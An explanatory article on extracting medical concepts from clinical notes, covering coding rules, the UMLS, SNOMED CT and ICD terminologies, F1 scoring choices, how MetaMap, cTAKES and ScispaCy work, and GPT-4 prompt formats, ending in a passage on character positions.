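# GPT-4 and Rule-Based Tools for Extracting Medical Concepts from Clinical Text

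## Extracting a medical concept and scoring the result

Clinical concept extraction turns the free text of medical records into entries from a terminology, a controlled list of medical concepts that each have an identifier. A concept is a medical meaning, such as myocardial infarction (a heart attack), whatever words express it. A mention is the text in a note that expresses the concept, so "MI" in one note and "heart attack" in another are two mentions of one concept. Extraction matches each mention to its concept's identifier and records whether the patient actually has the condition.

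Programs have extracted medical concepts from clinical text for decades. MetaMap, cTAKES, ScispaCy and similar software (the "classic tools" from here on) use dictionaries, rules or small statistical models. Since 2023, researchers have also tried giving a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 a note and written instructions, without training it on the task. Studies that compare the two approaches reach different conclusions about which is better. Some of that disagreement is real, but some comes from scoring, because the F1 scores that two studies report for extraction can measure quite different things.

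### What the codes leave out

Hospitals already hold coded diagnoses, but researchers still go back to the notes, in large part because of the rules that coders work under. In the United States, coders follow CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which govern the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. A coder assigns a diagnosis code because the provider, meaning the practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis, has stated that the patient has the condition. The code does not depend on the clinical criteria behind that statement. If a doctor records measurements that add up to a disease but never names the disease, the coder cannot assign a code for it.

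In the standard example, obesity, a coder may take a body mass index (BMI) from a dietitian's entry but may code obesity only if the patient's provider has documented it. The newer American obesity codes follow BMI bands. Salem Health's *New obesity diagnosis codes based on BMI* lists class 2 obesity as a BMI of 35.0 to 39.9, but a coder who sees a BMI of 37 and no diagnosis still cannot use that code.

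Coding also loses other facts. Coders normally don't code symptoms that routinely accompany a disease, so a cough disappears from the coded record once the doctor diagnoses pneumonia. They usually enter a diagnosis that is "borderline" at discharge as confirmed, unless the classification has a specific entry for the borderline state. They report each code at most once per encounter, however often the problem came up. They also have no diagnosis code for recording that a patient did not have chest pain.

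A code can also imply more evidence than there is. For HIV, the CDC rules accept the provider's statement that the patient is positive, with no test result on file. A researcher who wants patients who meet a clinical definition has to check the evidence for the code, much of which is in the notes.

Users of extracted concepts differ in which errors they can tolerate. Researchers use the concepts to build cohorts, groups of patients who share a condition. Missing a few patients may harm a study less than including a few wrong ones, provided the missed patients aren't all alike. Billing departments need the exact code, valid on the date of the visit and supported by words in the record. Public health teams watching for an outbreak mostly need counts that rise and fall with the disease, so a steady error rate may not matter much to them. Decision support has the least room for error because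 the software interrupts clinicians during care. False alarms teach them to ignore it, and a miss can leave a patient without a warning.

### One note, three steps

Here is an invented note, in the style that clinicians use when they are in a hurry:

"62M c/o SOB, denies CP. Father had MI. MCV 104, BMI 37."

Spelled out, the note describes a 62-year-old man who complains of shortness of breath and says he has no chest pain. His father had a myocardial infarction. His mean corpuscular volume, the average size of his red blood cells, is 104 femtolitres, and his BMI is 37. The correct reading looks like this.

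| Text | Concept | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| SOB | Shortness of breath | The patient has it |
| CP | Chest pain | The patient denies it |
| MI | Myocardial infarction | The father had it; the note reports none in the patient |
| MCV 104 | Mean corpuscular volume | A red-cell measurement, somewhat above the usual adult range of about 80 to 100 |
| BMI 37 | Body mass index | A measurement |
| (no words) | Obesity | Follows from the BMI, but the writer never states it |

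Extracting a concept takes three steps. The first is to find the mention, which means recognising that "SOB" is a medical term and that "62M" is not a drug dose. The second is to read its context to determine whether the condition is present or absent, whose it is, when it happened and how sure the writer was. The third is normalisation, also called entity linking, which assigns the mention its identifier in a terminology. This is separate from the first step because a program can correctly mark "CP" as a medical term and still link it to the wrong concept. "CP" can also stand for cerebral palsy.

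A classic tool may run these steps as separate modules, while a language model may return everything in a single reply. Either way, missing "MI" is a different error from attributing the infarction to the son. The second error is arguably worse because it puts a false diagnosis in a patient's record.

Obesity doesn't fit the scheme neatly, since the note never mentions it. Whether a system should report it depends on how the output will be used. A biller must not code it from this note, but a researcher assembling a cohort of obese patients should include this man. The same goes for macrocytosis (abnormally large red cells), which a reader might infer from the 104.

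### The terminologies

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) publishes the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which joins many terminologies and gives each concept one identifier across all of them, called a concept unique identifier (CUI). NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) describes the May 2026 release, which has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 sources, or about five names per concept. The previous release, described in NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2025AB Release Available* (2025), had about 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names from 190 sources. The five added sources are all translations, which helps explain why names grew by nearly 4% between the two releases while concepts grew by about 1%.

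SNOMED CT is one of the terminologies in the UMLS, and clinicians in more than eighty countries use it to record care. It has over 360,000 concepts, according to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*. Each has a numeric identifier, a fully specified name and, often, synonyms. A new edition comes out every month. NLM's *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026) lists the November 2026 edition, released on 30 October, as the current one.

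SNOMED CT identifiers are designed to carry no readable meaning. Myocardial infarction is 22298006 in SNOMED CT and C0027051 in the UMLS, and no one could work out either code from the meaning of the term. A program must look the code up or have memorised it, and language models working from memory sometimes produce codes that do not exist.

ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's disease classification, is much smaller and has a different purpose. It sorts conditions into categories for statistics and, in many countries, for payment. Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO releases ICD-11* reports that it has 14,400 codes. The American modification, ICD-10-CM, divides the categories much more finely, into more than 70,000 codes. It also changes every year. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* (2026) lists 190 new codes, 30 deleted and four revised from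 October 2026. ICD-11, which has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories according to WHO's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), took effect in January 2022, but American billing still uses the tenth revision.

ICD codes, unlike SNOMED CT identifiers, have visible structure. An ICD-10-CM code has three to seven characters. The first three give the category, and the later ones add detail such as the side of the body. A code that lacks a required character is invalid, so a system can choose the right category and still produce a code that no insurer will accept. Human coders don't rely on memory for these codes. The CDC procedure requires them to find the term in an alphabetic index and then verify the code in the full tabular list.

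Context can change the code. In ICD-10-CM, a patient's own new infarction belongs in category I21, while a father's infarction falls under Z82.49, family history of ischaemic heart disease and other circulatory disease. SNOMED CT has a branch for what it calls situations with explicit context. A mistake at the second step therefore leads to a wrong code at the third, even if the lookup works perfectly.

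Sometimes the right answer is no code, but software that always returns its closest match will still give one. For example, some doctors use "urosepsis" loosely for a urinary infection, while others use it for a bloodstream infection that began as one. The CDC guidelines give the term no default code and require the coder to ask the provider what they meant.

The terminologies are not interchangeable, even though maps exist between them. The map in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) runs only from SNOMED CT to ICD-10. Many detailed concepts share one ICD-10 code, so nobody can tell from the code alone which concept the doctor meant. The map covers findings, events and situations, but not drugs or procedures. Its target is WHO's 2016 version of ICD-10, so the map alone can't supply the codes for an American bill. The map also changes, and this one monthly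 release added 84 mapped concepts, changed 58 and retired 54. A study that doesn't name its release leaves some doubt about which identifiers counted as correct.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a system against a reference standard, the annotations that human readers have made on the same notes. Precision is the share of the system's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

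F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system that labels every word in the note gets perfect recall but a poor F1, because its precision is low.

Suppose the reference standard for the invented note has five mentions: "SOB", "CP", "MI", "MCV 104" and "BMI 37". Obesity is not included because no words in the note express it. A hypothetical system returns four mentions: "SOB", "CP", "Father had MI" and "MCV".

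Exact matching requires identical boundaries, so only "SOB" and "CP" count. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.44. Relaxed matching accepts any overlap, so all four outputs count. For the same outputs, precision rises to 4/4, recall rises to 4/5 and F1 doubles to 0.89.

Neither rule is obviously right. Under exact matching, the system loses credit for including "Father had", which does no harm and might even help a reader. Relaxed matching doesn't penalize it for dropping "104", the part a doctor would want to know.

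So far the scoring has tested only the first step. Suppose the system also records the infarction as the patient's own and links "CP" to cerebral palsy. If an answer must get all three steps right to count, these two errors bring the score back down.

| What counts as right | Right outputs (of 4) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact boundaries | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Any overlap | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
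| Any overlap, right context | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Any overlap, right context, right concept | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

All four rows are valid F1 scores for the same output, so an F1 of 0.89 in one paper and 0.44 in another may come from equally good systems.

Some studies give the system the correct mentions, ask only for identifiers, and report accuracy, the share of mentions that get the right identifier. This tests normalisation alone and tends to produce higher scores than a full run, where missed mentions also count against the system. If the system returns a ranked list of candidates, top-k accuracy is the share of mentions for which the right identifier is among the first k. Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts for all concepts before calculating the score, so common conditions dominate. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the scores for each concept, so a rare disease counts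 as much as high blood pressure.

### Counting mentions, documents or patients

Researchers also have to choose what to count. They can score whether the system found each mention, listed the right concepts for each document, or classified each patient correctly. This choice can change how the same systems rank.

In a hypothetical example, three patients are short of breath. The first has a long note that mentions it six times and two other notes that mention it once each. The second and third patients each have one note with one mention. In total, there are ten mentions in five documents. System A finds only the six mentions in the long note. System B finds one mention in each of the first patient's three notes. System C finds the mentions for the second and third patients but none for the first. None of the systems produces a false positive.

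| System | Mentions found | Documents found | Patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 2 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

A ranks first when results are scored by mention, B when they are scored by document, and C when they are scored by patient. C is the best choice for someone building a cohort, although it ranks last on the most common research measure.

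When results are counted per patient, missed mentions matter less and false alarms matter more, because records repeat information and a single detection is enough to count the patient as having the condition. If a system wrongly reports a disease in 1% of the notes of people who don't have it, and the errors are independent, a healthy patient with 100 notes has a 63% chance of at least one false report (1 − 0.99^100). Real errors are probably not independent, since clinicians copy text forward and the same phrase causes the same error each time, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 1%. Many projects therefore require two or more mentions before they count a patient, which lowers recall somewhat. Specificity, the share of unaffected patients whom the system correctly identifies as unaffected, measures this problem directly.

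### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned

Zero-shot prompting gives a model instructions but no worked examples. For the invented note, the prompt might ask for every symptom, disease and measurement, and explain how to mark anything the patient denies.

Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples to the prompt, such as three other notes with the correct answers filled in. The model doesn't change, so the examples have to be included in every prompt.

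Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples of the task, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Someone has to label those examples first, often hundreds or thousands of them, and the gain in performance may shrink on notes from a different hospital.

### Whose answers are correct

Calculating any of these scores means treating the reference standard as the truth, although it is only what some people decided. A second annotator might read the invented note just as carefully and mark "MCV" and "BMI" without their numbers. The two annotators would then agree exactly on three of the five mentions. A system that reproduced the second annotator's work perfectly would get an F1 of 0.60 against the first, even though no clinician would call it wrong.

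Projects deal with this by writing annotation rules, having two people mark each note and letting a third settle the differences. This makes the annotations consistent, though another team could settle the same questions differently. Annotators also still miss things in long notes, and when a system finds a mention that both overlooked, the scoring counts it as a false positive.

Some studies use the hospital's billing codes as the reference standard to avoid the cost of annotation. The codes are plentiful, and trained people assign them, but under rules written for another purpose. If a note says "BMI 37" and the provider never wrote "obesity," a coder following the CDC rules correctly leaves obesity out. A system that reports obesity from that note would lose a point, even though the patient is obese.

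## How MetaMap, cTAKES and ScispaCy work

MetaMap, cTAKES and ScispaCy all assign identifiers by comparing the words of a note with the names that the UMLS lists for each concept. They differ in how they choose which words to compare and in how close a match has to be. Every identifier comes from a stored list, so the tools can return the wrong one but can't return one that doesn't exist. Most of their errors come from short abbreviations and words with several meanings. The effect of these errors depends heavily on the task. MetaMap and cTAKES found about half of the concepts in a set of notes in one test, and around nine in ten in another.

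### MetaMap

Alan Aronson and colleagues at the NLM built MetaMap to improve retrieval from MEDLINE, a database of medical articles. They designed it for search queries, titles and abstracts, and its use on hospital notes came later.

*MetaMap* (Aronson, 2006) describes five steps. First, a parser divides the text into short phrases and marks the head of each one, which is the term that the other words modify, such as "complications" in "ocular complications".

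MetaMap then generates variants of the words in the phrase, using tables of synonyms and abbreviations and the SPECIALIST lexicon, an NLM dictionary. Each variant has a distance from the original word, which is the sum of the steps taken to reach it. A different spelling adds 0, an inflection such as a plural adds 1, a synonym or abbreviation adds 2, and a derived word, such as "oculus" from "ocular", adds 3. MetaMap reaches "vision" from "ocular" through "eye", "optic" and "optical", at a distance of 9.

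In the third step, MetaMap retrieves every UMLS name that contains at least one of the variants. For "obstructive sleep apnea", *MetaMap Evaluation* (Aronson, 2001) reports 130 names, including "obstructive jaundice" and "sleep walking". In normal use, MetaMap discards names with words that the phrase doesn't account for, which removes both of these.

It scores the remaining candidates from 0 to 1,000:

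score = 1,000 × (centrality + variation + 2 × coverage + 2 × cohesiveness) / 6

Centrality is 1 if the candidate matches the head of the phrase and 0 otherwise. Variation is 4 / (D + 4), where D is the variant's distance, averaged over the matching words. Coverage is the share of words that take part in the match. MetaMap calculates it separately for the phrase and for the UMLS name, then averages the two with double weight on the name. Cohesiveness works the same way, except that it adds the squared lengths of the unbroken runs of matching words and divides the sum by the square of the total length, so a match in scattered pieces scores lower.

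"Sleep Apneas" is a candidate for the phrase "obstructive sleep apnea". It matches the head of the phrase, so centrality is 1. "Sleep" is identical and "apneas" differs by one inflection, so variation is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The match uses two of the three words in the phrase and both words in the name, so coverage is (2/3 + 2 × 1) / 3 = 0.889. Cohesiveness is (4/9 + 2 × 1) / 3 = 0.815. Aronson's figures for this candidate and two others are below.

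| Candidate | Centrality | Variation | Coverage | Cohesiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructive sleep apnoea | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Sleep Apneas | 1 | 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 884 |
| Sleepy | 1 | 0.571 | 0.778 | 0.704 | 755 |

In the last step, MetaMap combines candidates that match different parts of the phrase and scores each combination with the same formula. "Obstructive" plus "Sleep Apneas" covers all three words but scores only 890 because the match is in two pieces, so MetaMap chooses the higher-scoring single concept.

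Aronson set the weights by experiment and found that modest changes to them had little effect on the ranking. A bigger problem is that the score measures how alike the words are, not whether the meaning is right. "Sleepy" is a poor match for "obstructive sleep apnea" but still scores 755, partly because the lexicon lists the whole phrase as one term, so any word in it counts as the head. If the head were "apnea" alone, "Sleepy" would score 589. Even an exact match can be wrong. Aronson found that "the numeric values" matched a UMLS concept for social values, a term from psychology.

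*An overview of MetaMap* (Aronson and Lang, 2010) reports that MetaMap handled most MEDLINE records in well under a minute, but that a few long phrases full of abbreviations could take hours. The NLM later wrote a faster version, MetaMapLite, which looks for the longest matching name and leaves out derived words and disambiguation.

### cTAKES

Developers at the Mayo Clinic started building cTAKES for clinical notes in 2006. It runs each note through a chain of modules, each of which adds labels that later modules use.

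The first modules in cTAKES mark the sections of the note and the ends of sentences. A tokenizer splits each sentence into words, numbers and punctuation, and a normaliser reduces words to a base form so that "infarctions" and "infarction" match the same entry. A tagger labels each word's part of speech, and a chunker groups words into phrases. cTAKES then looks up the text in a dictionary of UMLS names. Further modules determine whether the writer denies the finding, how certain the finding is, and whether it concerns the patient or a relative. The output for each mention gives its position, its code and these context labels.

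cTAKES is a hybrid because several of its early modules are statistical models trained on clinical text, while its lookup uses a fixed list. A mistake in an early module can cause errors in later ones. In the invented note "denies CP. Father had MI", a sentence splitter that missed the full stop after "CP" would treat the note as one sentence, and the negation module might then apply "denies" to "MI" as well as "CP".

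The cTAKES lookup has no equivalent of MetaMap's score for partial matches. In *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*, Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020) note that the core cTAKES library needs plug-ins to handle misspellings, reworded terms such as "failure of kidneys" for "kidney failure", and ambiguous terms. They developed a competing tool, MedCAT, but their criticism is consistent with how cTAKES is designed.

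### ScispaCy and QuickUMLS

Unlike a rule-based tool, ScispaCy uses a model trained on annotated biomedical text to recognise which parts of a sentence are medical terms. The model can mark a term that no dictionary contains, as long as the term and its surroundings resemble the training text. Kraljevic and colleagues describe ScispaCy as mainly a tool for finding mentions of medical terms, with limited ability to link them to concepts.

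The linker compares each mention with UMLS names by their character n-grams, which are short overlapping runs of letters. In runs of three, "infarction" becomes inf, nfa, far, arc, rct, cti, tio and ion. It gives more weight to runs that few names contain, then retrieves the names that overlap most with the mention. A typing error changes only some of the runs, so "infarcton" still shares five of its seven with the correct spelling. Kraljevic and colleagues report that MetaMap can't handle misspellings.

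*Improving Broad-Coverage Medical Entity Linking with Semantic Type Prediction and Large-Scale Datasets* (Vashishth, Newman-Griffis and colleagues, 2020) reports that ScispaCy's linker returns at most five candidate concepts by default. The linker ranks them only by the letters in the mention. The rest of the sentence helps ScispaCy find the mention but does not affect the ranking.

QuickUMLS matches text to UMLS names without a trained mention finder. It compares short runs of words with the names by shared character sequences and keeps any match above a similarity threshold. This is fast and tolerates misspellings, but it can also match a phrase to a similarly spelled name with a different meaning. Vashishth and colleagues tested five tools on four datasets, and QuickUMLS had the lowest exact-match F1 on three of them. On the only dataset of clinical notes, it scored 0.17, compared with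 0.34 for MetaMap.

### Running "SOB" and "MI" through the tools

A tool's output for "SOB" and "MI" in the invented note depends on its version and dictionary, but the published rules show where errors can occur.

MetaMap can expand an abbreviation by finding its definition in the text, where the full term is followed by the abbreviation in brackets, as in "adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH)". Journal articles define abbreviations this way, but a doctor in a hurry doesn't, and the note never defines "SOB". MetaMap can also use its stored table of abbreviations. If the table links "SOB" to "shortness of breath", the distance is 2, variation falls to 0.667 and the correct concept scores 944. Any concept with the bare name "SOB" would score 1,000 and rank above it, even if its meaning were wrong for the note. An entry in the form "SOB - Shortness of breath" wouldn't help, because MetaMap discards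 such names for their extra words, as Aronson shows with "OSA - Obstructive sleep apnea".

The abbreviation "MI" is harder for MetaMap. Aronson and Lang stopped MetaMap from generating variants of one- and two-letter words because they led to so many false matches. MetaMap therefore can't expand "MI", and finds myocardial infarction only if the UMLS lists "MI" as a name for it. If the UMLS also lists "MI" as a name for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, both concepts score 1,000. An optional module breaks such ties by choosing the concept whose semantic type (a broad UMLS category such as disease or drug) best suits the surrounding text. The module could distinguish a heart attack from the state of Michigan, but not from a leaking valve, because both conditions are diseases.

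cTAKES depends on its dictionary to recognise abbreviations, and it seems more likely to miss two-letter ones. In *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, Reátegui and Ratté (2018) found that cTAKES recognised "CHF" (congestive heart failure), "PVD" (peripheral vascular disease) and "CAD" (coronary artery disease) but missed "OA" (osteoarthritis). cTAKES has a setting for the shortest word it will look up, and a three-letter minimum would produce this pattern, although they don't give the cause. MetaMap missed "CAD". Its users can supply their own list of abbreviations, which would probably have allowed it to recognise the term, but Reátegui and Ratté left the list out so that both tools ran under the same conditions.

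ScispaCy's problem is different because its linker compares three-letter sequences. "SOB" shares none with "shortness of breath", so the linker can reach the concept only through a UMLS name that includes the abbreviation. "MI" gives it even less to compare. The linker also ranks the candidates for "MI" in the same order whether the note is about a heart attack or a heart valve problem.

Ordinary words cause similar errors. Cardiologists write "ST depression" for a dip in one part of a heart tracing, and both MetaMap and cTAKES label it as the mental illness. In Reátegui and Ratté's test, about 30% of the patients each tool flagged for depression were false positives.

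The NLM tried to reduce ambiguity in MetaMap by hand. "Cold" was a name for six UMLS concepts, and the NLM suppressed three of them, including chronic obstructive airway disease. This makes sense for journal articles, but some doctors write "COLD" for chronic obstructive lung disease, and the suppression removes the meaning they intend. Manual review also struggled to keep up. Aronson and Lang report that the number of ambiguous names still in use rose by 39% in one year, from 26,084 to 36,266.

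Choosing a term's most common meaning works well on average but fails on the cases that need judgement. *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction* (Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "pt", which appeared 17 times in the training notes for a 2019 competition. It meant prothrombin time (a clotting test) 15 times, physical therapy once and a pulse at the ankle once. A system that always answered "prothrombin time" would be right 88% of the time without reading the sentence. Trained systems also handled ambiguity poorly. On the 114 mentions in the test notes where a term didn't have its usual meaning, the best of the ten leading systems got 7% right.

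Using the surrounding words seems to help. MedCAT, Kraljevic and colleagues' tool, combines a dictionary lookup with a learned profile of the words that tend to appear near each concept. It reached an F1 of 0.74 on a set of clinical notes, compared with 0.63 for MetaMap and 0.60 for cTAKES.

### Half of the concepts, or nine in ten

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know how much of a note's medical content the tools would find. Two annotators marked diseases, drugs, tests, body parts, normal findings and expressions of time in 11 sections of intensive care notes. They also marked shorter concepts inside longer ones, so "severe asthma exacerbation" produced four annotations: the whole term, "severe", "asthma" and "asthma exacerbation". Where two UMLS codes seemed equally valid, they accepted both. They made 1,271 annotations with at least one code.

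| Type of concept | Annotations | MetaMap: found | MetaMap: found and coded correctly | cTAKES: found | cTAKES: found and coded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,271 | 64% | 48% | 52% | 46% |
| Signs and symptoms | 168 | 68% | 62% | 83% | 82% |
| Diseases | 164 | 68% | 52% | 64% | 62% |
| Body parts | 84 | 40% | 22% | 72% | 66% |
| Treatments and prevention | 71 | 58% | 30% | 38% | 24% |
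| Expressions of time | 41 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

MetaMap found more of the mentions, but cTAKES gave the right code to 89% of those it found, compared with 75% for MetaMap. As a result, the two tools were almost level overall, though they differed widely on particular types of concept. cTAKES was clearly the better choice for symptoms, but it found no expressions of time, presumably because its default pipeline doesn't search for them.

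Reátegui and Ratté asked a much narrower question. They used 412 discharge summaries of patients with obesity to test whether each tool could identify which of 14 related conditions the patient had. With one UMLS code per condition, the average F-score was 0.82 for MetaMap and 0.84 for cTAKES. When they also accepted related codes, such as those for insulin-dependent and non-insulin-dependent diabetes alongside the general diabetes code, the averages rose to 0.88 and 0.89.

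Recall is the fairer comparison because the F-scores include precision, which Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure. Recall was 48% and 46% in their test, and 88% and 91% in Reátegui and Ratté's. The choice of concepts explains some of the gap, since common diseases have well-known names. But it can't explain most of the gap, because recall in Agrawal and colleagues' test was only 52% and 62% even for diseases alone.

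Counting by document probably matters more, because a tool has to find only one mention per summary. A tool that finds half of all mentions has an 88% chance of finding at least one of three (1 − 0.5^3) if its misses are independent. Often they aren't, because a tool whose vocabulary lacks "CAD" will miss it every time. MetaMap's recall for coronary artery disease was only 0.45 with a single code.

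Accepting related codes raised recall by about ten points. For diabetes, MetaMap's recall rose from 0.65 to 0.89. This looser matching suits research better than billing. The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because Reátegui and Ratté chose which conditions to regroup after seeing which had scored badly, then tested the new groups on the same summaries. However, filtering out negated mentions and family history, which they didn't do, would have raised precision.

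How a tool handles long terms also affects its score. Agrawal and colleagues looked at 174 long terms that contained shorter concepts. cTAKES missed 100 of them, but in 54 of those it correctly coded one of the shorter concepts. Most reference standards record only the longest term and would count all 54 as failures. In the 2019 competition data, "breast on the left side" was annotated with the code for left breast, but MetaMap and cTAKES found "breast" and returned the code for that. MetaMap scored 59% on those data and cTAKES scored 47%. The best competition entry scored 85%, but competitors were given the boundaries of each mention, while the two tools had to find them.

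The same tools can score differently even on similar notes. Vashishth et al. and Kraljevic et al. both ran MetaMap, cTAKES and ScispaCy on clinical notes from the ShARe project and on MedMentions, a collection of research abstracts. The scores below are for exact matches with the right code.

| Tool | Notes, F1 (Vashishth and colleagues) | Notes, F1 (Kraljevic and colleagues) | Abstracts, F1 (Vashishth and colleagues) | Abstracts, F1 (Kraljevic and colleagues) |
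|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 0.338 | 0.630 | 0.367 | 0.368 |
| cTAKES | 0.323 | 0.601 | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| ScispaCy | 0.254 | 0.561 | 0.372 | 0.429 |

The two teams' scores largely agree on the abstracts, but the second team's scores on the notes are about twice the first's. The cause of this gap is unclear because the teams used different selections of the ShARe notes, and other details of the set-up may well have differed. The tools rank in the same order in both papers. MetaMap leads on notes and ScispaCy on abstracts, which fits ScispaCy's training on research text. A single study's ranking of the tools is probably more trustworthy than its F1 scores.

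### Too many concepts, and a dictionary that changes

Agrawal and colleagues measured only recall, so their test did not penalize tools for returning extra concepts, and MetaMap returns many. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) ran MetaMap on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that mostly describe a patient. The questions average 116.6 words, and MetaMap returned an average of 116.5 concepts per question, or about one per word. ScispaCy returned roughly half as many. Exam questions are tidier than hospital notes, so the rate on notes may differ.

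A high count could just mean the text contains many medical terms. To find out, Zeng and colleagues checked by hand every link the two tools made for 40 answer options.

| Tool | Links | Correct | True but uninformative | Wrong | Options with at least one correct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 180 | 64 (36%) | 45 | 71 | 40 of 40 |
| ScispaCy | 122 | 57 (47%) | 23 | 42 | 36 of 40 |

The sample is small, and answer options are harder than full sentences because they are short fragments with little context. Still, MetaMap's trade-off is clear. It found the right concept for every option but also returned nearly twice as many wrong or useless concepts as right ones.

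Users usually reduce the extra matches by keeping only certain semantic types, such as diseases and symptoms. Vashishth and colleagues trained a model to predict the type of each mention, then dropped candidates of any other type before the tool selected a concept. On clinical notes, this raised exact-match F1 by 4.8 points for QuickUMLS and 3.1 for ScispaCy, but only 0.3 for MetaMap. A type filter can remove a drug that shares its name with a symptom, but it can't remove a wrong candidate of the right type, such as the wrong disease.

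The results also depend on which release of the UMLS supplies the names. Zeng and colleagues kept ScispaCy's mention finder fixed and changed only the dictionary behind the linker. ScispaCy linked an average of 57.7 concepts per MedQA question with the 2020AA release, 71.8 with 2021AA, and 67.5 with 2023AA. Each newer release changed the set of linked concepts for at least 99.4% of the questions. When they limited the dictionary to two of the UMLS's source vocabularies, as some published systems do, only about one concept per question remained.

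Yet of the 25 papers on medical question answering with the UMLS that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, 84% didn't name the release.

### Maintenance

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) no longer maintains MetaMap. The NLM's *Indexing Initiative* page gives 31 December 2024 as the end of maintenance for its tools, and MetaMap is one of the two tools it describes. Development seems to have slowed well before that, since the recent news on the NLM's MetaMap page is the release of MetaMap 2020 in May 2020.

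According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, the 2025AB release of the UMLS also discontinued the MetaMap content view, a selection of UMLS content marked for use with the program. MetaMap still runs, but anyone who wants to use it with a current UMLS release now has to select that content another way.

cTAKES is in better shape. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project, published the latest stable version, 6.0.0, on 16 September 2024. For ScispaCy, the dictionary may be a bigger concern than the software. Zeng and colleagues give its default as UMLS 2020AA, so a hospital that installs ScispaCy and leaves the settings alone will miss any concept that the UMLS has added since 2020.

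## How GPT-4 is prompted to find medical terms

GPT-4 works from instructions, unlike MetaMap, cTAKES and ScispaCy, which come with dictionaries of medical terms. A user describes the wanted terms in ordinary language, GPT-4 writes a reply, and a short program uses the reply to locate the terms in the note. Better instructions raise GPT-4's score, sometimes by a lot, but a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled text still does better in most tests.

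### A prompt for the invented note

A full prompt describes the task, defines the terms to find, sets the output format and, if it is few-shot, gives worked examples. A zero-shot prompt for the invented note could look like this:

```
Copy the note below and mark every medical problem and every test.
Put <problem> and </problem> around each problem.
Put <test> and </test> around each test.
A problem is a symptom, sign or disease. Mark it even if the
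patient denies it or a relative had it.
A test is an examination or measurement. Include its value.
Do not change, expand or correct the text.
```

Note: 62M c/o SOB, denies CP. Father had MI. MCV 104, BMI 37.
```

The definition of a problem includes conditions that the patient denies or that a relative had, because this prompt only finds mentions. Reading the context and choosing the code come later. A correct reply repeats the note with the tags added:

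```
62M c/o <problem>SOB</problem>, denies <problem>CP</problem>.
Father had <problem>MI</problem>. <test>MCV 104</test>,
<test>BMI 37</test>.
```

The few-shot version adds two examples:

```
(same instructions as above)

Example: 48F c/o HA, no fever. BP 150/95.
Marked: 48F c/o <problem>HA</problem>, no <problem>fever</problem>.
<test>BP 150/95</test>.

Example: Mother has DM. Hb 9.1 today.
Marked: Mother has <problem>DM</problem>. <test>Hb 9.1</test> today.

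Note: 62M c/o SOB, denies CP. Father had MI. MCV 104, BMI 37.
```

Here "HA" means headache, "DM" means diabetes mellitus and "Hb" means haemoglobin. The examples show details that are tedious to spell out as rules, such as that abbreviations count as mentions and that "Mother has" and "today" stay outside the tags.

### From the reply back to the note

A rule-based tool matches words in the note itself, so it can record where each mention starts and ends. GPT-4 generates new text, so a program has to work out which characters of the note each answer refers to. Without those positions, researchers can't score exact boundaries or highlight the right words for a clinician to check. How hard the positions are to find depends on the output format.

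| Format | Output for "SOB" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| List | SOB | The text may occur twice in the note, or not at all |
| List with positions | SOB, start 8, end 11 | The numbers may be wrong |
| One label per word | outside, outside, problem, outside... | There may be too many or too few labels |
| Tagged copy | The whole note, with tags around "SOB" | The copy may differ from the note |

These are only the main types. *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares twelve formats on small models.

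With a plain list, the program searches the note for each item. In the invented note, a search for "MI" finds both the father's infarction and the letters inside "BMI", so the program has to accept whole words only. The search fails if the model has reworded the term. Hu, Ameer and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Clinical Entity Recognition using ChatGPT*, told ChatGPT to extract terms "without rephrasing", but it still turned "unresponsive" into "unresponsiveness". It also listed "difficulty breathing" for a patient whose note never used those words. A reworded term can count as two errors, a false positive and a missed mention. ChatGPT also tended to list a repeated term only once, so the researchers removed duplicates before scoring.

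Asking GPT-4 for the positions of terms is unreliable because language models count characters badly. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, and the model receives a number for each chunk. The chunks vary in length, and their lengths aren't included in the input. To give the correct start of "MI", which is 35 when counting from zero, GPT-4 would have to add up the lengths of all the chunks before it. Instead, it generates the digits as it generates any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. The result is often close, but if both positions are one too low, the program extracts a space and an "M" rather than "MI".

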